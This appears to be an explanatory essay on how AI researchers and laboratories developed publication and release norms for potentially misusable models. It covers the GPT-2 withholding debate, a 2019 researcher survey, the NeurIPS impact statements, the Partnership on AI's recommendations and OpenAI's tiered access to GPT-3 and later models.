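These figures suggest that withholding a model's weights usually keeps an ability out of reach for months rather than years, but they compare whole generations of models and do not show the delay for any particular ability. Half a year is long enough to repair many software flaws. It is much less useful against fraud or propaganda, for which Shevlane and Dafoe found no good equivalent of a patch.

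## What AI researchers wanted and which publication norms they adopted

OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly to make other researchers think about what they publish. According to a review of 2019 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers criticised the decision, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it. The field did not agree on firm norms that year. The loudest critics may not have been typical researchers, and a survey from that autumn gives a better idea of what their colleagues thought.

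### The survey of autumn 2019

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They e-mailed 3,030 people between 16 September and 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had released three of the four versions of GPT-2, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

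One survey question was about a narrowly defined form of review before publication. If a project had some chance of doing harm, its lead and senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing it. The discussion had to be able to change the outcome, such as by leading them to leave out part of the work. Asked to consider the time this would take researchers, 20% of respondents strongly agreed that institutions should do it and another 39% somewhat agreed, while about a third disagreed.

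That commitment is modest because a researcher could support it without ever withholding anything, and the definition did not require anyone from outside the project to take part.

Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each person scored three of seven parts from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A score of 3 meant that researchers should feel encouraged to share, and a 4 meant that they needed a very strong reason not to.

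| Part of the research | Average score |
|---|---|
| General description of the methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

While 84% of respondents thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Few respondents therefore held a rule that OpenAI would have broken by withholding GPT-2's weights. But they may not have been thinking of misuse. Code, data and models got similar scores, and a fear of misuse would probably have lowered the score for models most. Ordinary reasons not to share, such as privacy, effort and commercial value, apply to all three.

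Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between universities and companies. People with first degrees from Asia supported sharing trained models more strongly (4.04) than those with first degrees from North America (3.16), but these groups had only 45 and 34 members.

People who knew more about AI safety research, or wanted it to have a higher priority, were more likely to support review before publication but no less willing to share their work. Perhaps they were content with the field's usual openness and saw review as a way to catch rare exceptions. The analysis could also have hidden a difference in willingness to share, because it averaged each person's answers about three randomly chosen parts of the research. Someone who worried only about sharing trained models would have had an average close to everyone else's.

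The survey also defined "AI safety" broadly, to include work on making systems more reliable and easier to interpret, and 68% of respondents wanted it to have a higher priority. In a similar survey in 2016 the figure was 47%, but that survey defined safety research differently, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

Zhang and colleagues had no earlier answers to the publication questions for comparison, so their results don't establish that the debate changed anyone's mind. The respondents also differed somewhat from the researchers who did not reply. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% in a sample of non-respondents, and respondents' work had been cited less. The survey also asked what researchers approved of, which may differ from what they do.

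### Three kinds of belief and five questions

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested that disagreements among researchers usually come from specific beliefs about risks, whether restrictions work, and what the field will need later. Some people, however, value openness for its own sake and will oppose any restriction.

Suppose a university team writes a paper about a program that reads lips in silent video. It would help people who have lost their voices, but it would also let a stalker or a secret police force follow a conversation across a street. Two of the authors, Ana and Ben, disagree about releasing it:

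- **Risks.** Ana is afraid of the stalker. Ben is afraid that a few rich companies and governments will be the only ones to have the program.
- **Whether restrictions work.** Ana thinks a six-month delay would give people time to protect themselves. Ben expects another team to publish the same thing within weeks.
- **Future needs.** Ana expects much more powerful versions soon and wants researchers to practise caution now. Ben thinks those versions are decades away, so the practice would be wasted.

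Ana and Ben could settle some of this by finding out how many other teams are working on lip-reading and how quickly the programs are improving. They would make less progress by arguing about whether openness is good.

Whittlestone and Ovadya then listed five questions the field would have to answer before it could have a working publication norm. The answers below are for the invented paper.

| Question | Possible answer |
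|---|---|
| What ways of releasing research are there? | The paper alone, or with the code or the trained model; now or in six months; to everyone or only to speech clinics |
| When should researchers choose each one? | Release everything if the program needs a cooperative speaker who faces the camera; withhold the model if it works on strangers at a distance |
| What process should lead to the decision? | The team tests the program on distant speakers before submitting the paper, writes down its reasons and reconsiders after six months |
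| Who should take part? | The authors, a speech therapist, a patient, a privacy lawyer and a researcher with nothing to gain from the paper |
| Who should manage and pay for all this? | The university, which would have to check every clinic that asks for the model |

The last question is easy to overlook, but its answer limits the answers to the others. If the university will not pay anyone to check the clinics, the team cannot really release the model only to them. Zellers had to do such checks for Grover himself.

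Researchers were already choosing between forms of release, usually for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that few laboratories always published everything needed to run their systems. Google had said publicly that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it. It compared the likely benefit with the harm, and considered how unusual the work was and whether anything could reduce the danger. These factors are sensible, but an outsider could not use them to predict what Google would publish.

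### Crootof's proposal

Less than two weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, published *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She gave OpenAI credit for explaining its decision and sharing the larger models with partners, but she thought it had looked mainly at deliberate misuse and bias. She proposed that researchers also consider accidents, slower changes to society, how long a harm would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the public would lose if they did not publish.

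She also wanted them to ask whether the people harmed would find out and be able to get compensation. If a stranger used the lip-reading program to read someone's private conversation from a video, that person would probably never know. A laboratory could therefore release the program, receive no complaints and wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

Like Brundage and colleagues, Crootof wanted laboratories to explain why they withheld work. She thought public criticism of weak excuses would also clarify the norms over time. But she warned against excessive caution, because anyone who thinks only about how hard it is to undo a publication will never publish anything. She therefore wanted researchers to agree on principles before they had a particular result to argue about.

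In her article, she did not explain how to weigh the factors against each other or say which body should do it. She was more specific about incentives. Funders could require a risk assessment before paying for research, and the law could make companies liable for harm. Either measure would give researchers a reason to follow the norm even if they did not care about it.

### What authors wrote for NeurIPS

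The first large test of a publication norm in the field came in 2020, when NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Reviewers could refer papers to ethics advisers, and the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

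In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, roughly in line with the instructions.

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Statements averaged 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. Across all the statements, "privacy" appeared 403 times and "malicious" only 113 times, so at most 6% of them used the word "malicious". Some authors probably described misuse in other terms, but misuse, the worry behind OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2, does not seem to have concerned most authors.

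Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS. The great majority had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statements, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone outside for help. The respondents regarded the statement as a "burden", according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). In the 2019 survey, a majority had supported a discussion of at least an hour for risky work. The two surveys had different samples, and many NeurIPS papers carried little risk, but researchers may well have been more willing to support reflection on risks than to spend time on it.

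The conference was partly to blame because it gave authors little guidance. Ashurst and colleagues thought some had confused the statement with the ones in grant applications, which are meant to advertise benefits. More encouragingly, they found that three-quarters of the theory papers included a real statement, although many of their authors could have opted out, and that some statements were thorough. A one-year trial was too short to show what authors would have done with better instructions and more practice.

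In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could now put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards a slightly longer page limit, so it shared limited space with the technical material.

NeurIPS did not ask authors to withhold anything in either version. It had adopted a norm of describing possible harm, but authors still decided whether to publish their code or weights.

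### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, the coalition that had advised Salesforce on its language model, spent two years consulting researchers. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report what their work adds, what it might lead to and how much computing it used.
2. They should make conversations about consequences a normal part of research.
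3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a project can still change.
4. They should praise people who point out risks.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have discussed consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

Separating the last two is the best idea in the document. If the same reviewers grade an author's honesty about risks and then reject the paper because of those risks, authors will learn not to disclose them. The report on computing is also more useful than it looks, because a reviewer can use it to estimate who could afford to copy the work.

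The Partnership on AI acknowledged that researchers might treat the new duties as a formality, or feel safe just because they had completed them. It also acknowledged that a careful account of how to misuse a program might help someone do so. In that case, it said, authors should give the account to reviewers but leave it out of the published paper.

### Why AI got no equivalent of the biosecurity board

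The Partnership also encouraged researchers to consider an advisory body like the US biosecurity board, which had advised on the bird-flu papers, but it saw several obstacles. The United States had created that board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, and there had been no comparable shock in AI. AI researchers had no common way to say which work was dangerous, such as the biosafety levels that biologists had agreed on. Reviewers were already overworked, and few of them knew enough about the consequences of AI to judge them.

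The field was also hard to coordinate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which held two public consultations with the Partnership in May 2020, blamed the lack of norms on fragmented AI development and funding. Many researchers worked for companies, whose reasons for secrecy were hard to check, and many published online, so a board could not rely on journals to enforce its advice.

Respondents to the 2019 survey rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific organisations scored 2.12 and the US government 0.94. Researchers would also have had little goodwill towards a government board that advised them, and a more trusted scientific society could not have forced a company to follow its advice.

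These obstacles did not rule out a board. The biosecurity board was only advisory and dealt with papers one at a time. But an advisory board needs laboratories to bring it their decisions, and by 2021 the laboratory that had started the discussion was selling access to its best model rather than deciding when to publish it.

### GPT-3 becomes a product

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI announced that outsiders could send text to GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2, and receive its answers, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. This was the central access that Brundage and colleagues had described in 2018. The service began as a free trial for selected users, but OpenAI intended it as a commercial product. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now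 wanted to sell it.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, including its work on safety. The model was so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used a published copy. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access.

The second reason explains why OpenAI offered a service but not why it withheld the weights. It could have released them as well, so that small firms could use the service while universities and large companies ran their own copies. OpenAI would then have lost some control and probably some customers, so safety and money remain the reasons for withholding the weights.

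Some evidence supports the safety explanation. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, and was wary of any that would let people generate unlimited text on any subject. It said it would cut off users who produced spam or harassment. A company interested only in sales would have turned fewer people away, although a scandal would also have hurt its business. OpenAI also gave some researchers access, including people at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where Zellers's team had built Grover.

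But OpenAI listed money first among its reasons, and the commercial motive better explains how long the restriction lasted. OpenAI ended GPT-2's staged release by publishing the full weights. It later told the NTIA, a US government agency, that it did so once it had seen no significant misuse. For GPT-3, it promised to broaden access over time, which it could do without ever publishing the weights. Both motives were probably real, and OpenAI did not have to choose between them because restricting access served both.

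OpenAI's experience gave the safety argument some support. After running the service for about two years, the company reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. A developer that cannot predict misuse has good reason to keep the power to change its rules. Unpredictable misuse is also a problem for any norm that relies on authors to foresee harm before they publish.

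The new publication norms had little effect on the decision about releasing GPT-3, because they applied only to the paper and outsiders lacked the model itself. The paper was exemplary by the standards of NeurIPS, where it won a best-paper award in 2020 and had the longest impact statement, at 4,337 words.

OpenAI now gives different users different levels of access to the same model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Customers would get the model with safeguards against such work, while a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber capabilities first, followed by more people working on defence. This policy again serves both safety and commerce, since OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity as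 a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Other companies still publish the weights of their models, which Epoch AI estimated to be six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly Astra's abilities by the spring of 2027, ending the defenders' head start.
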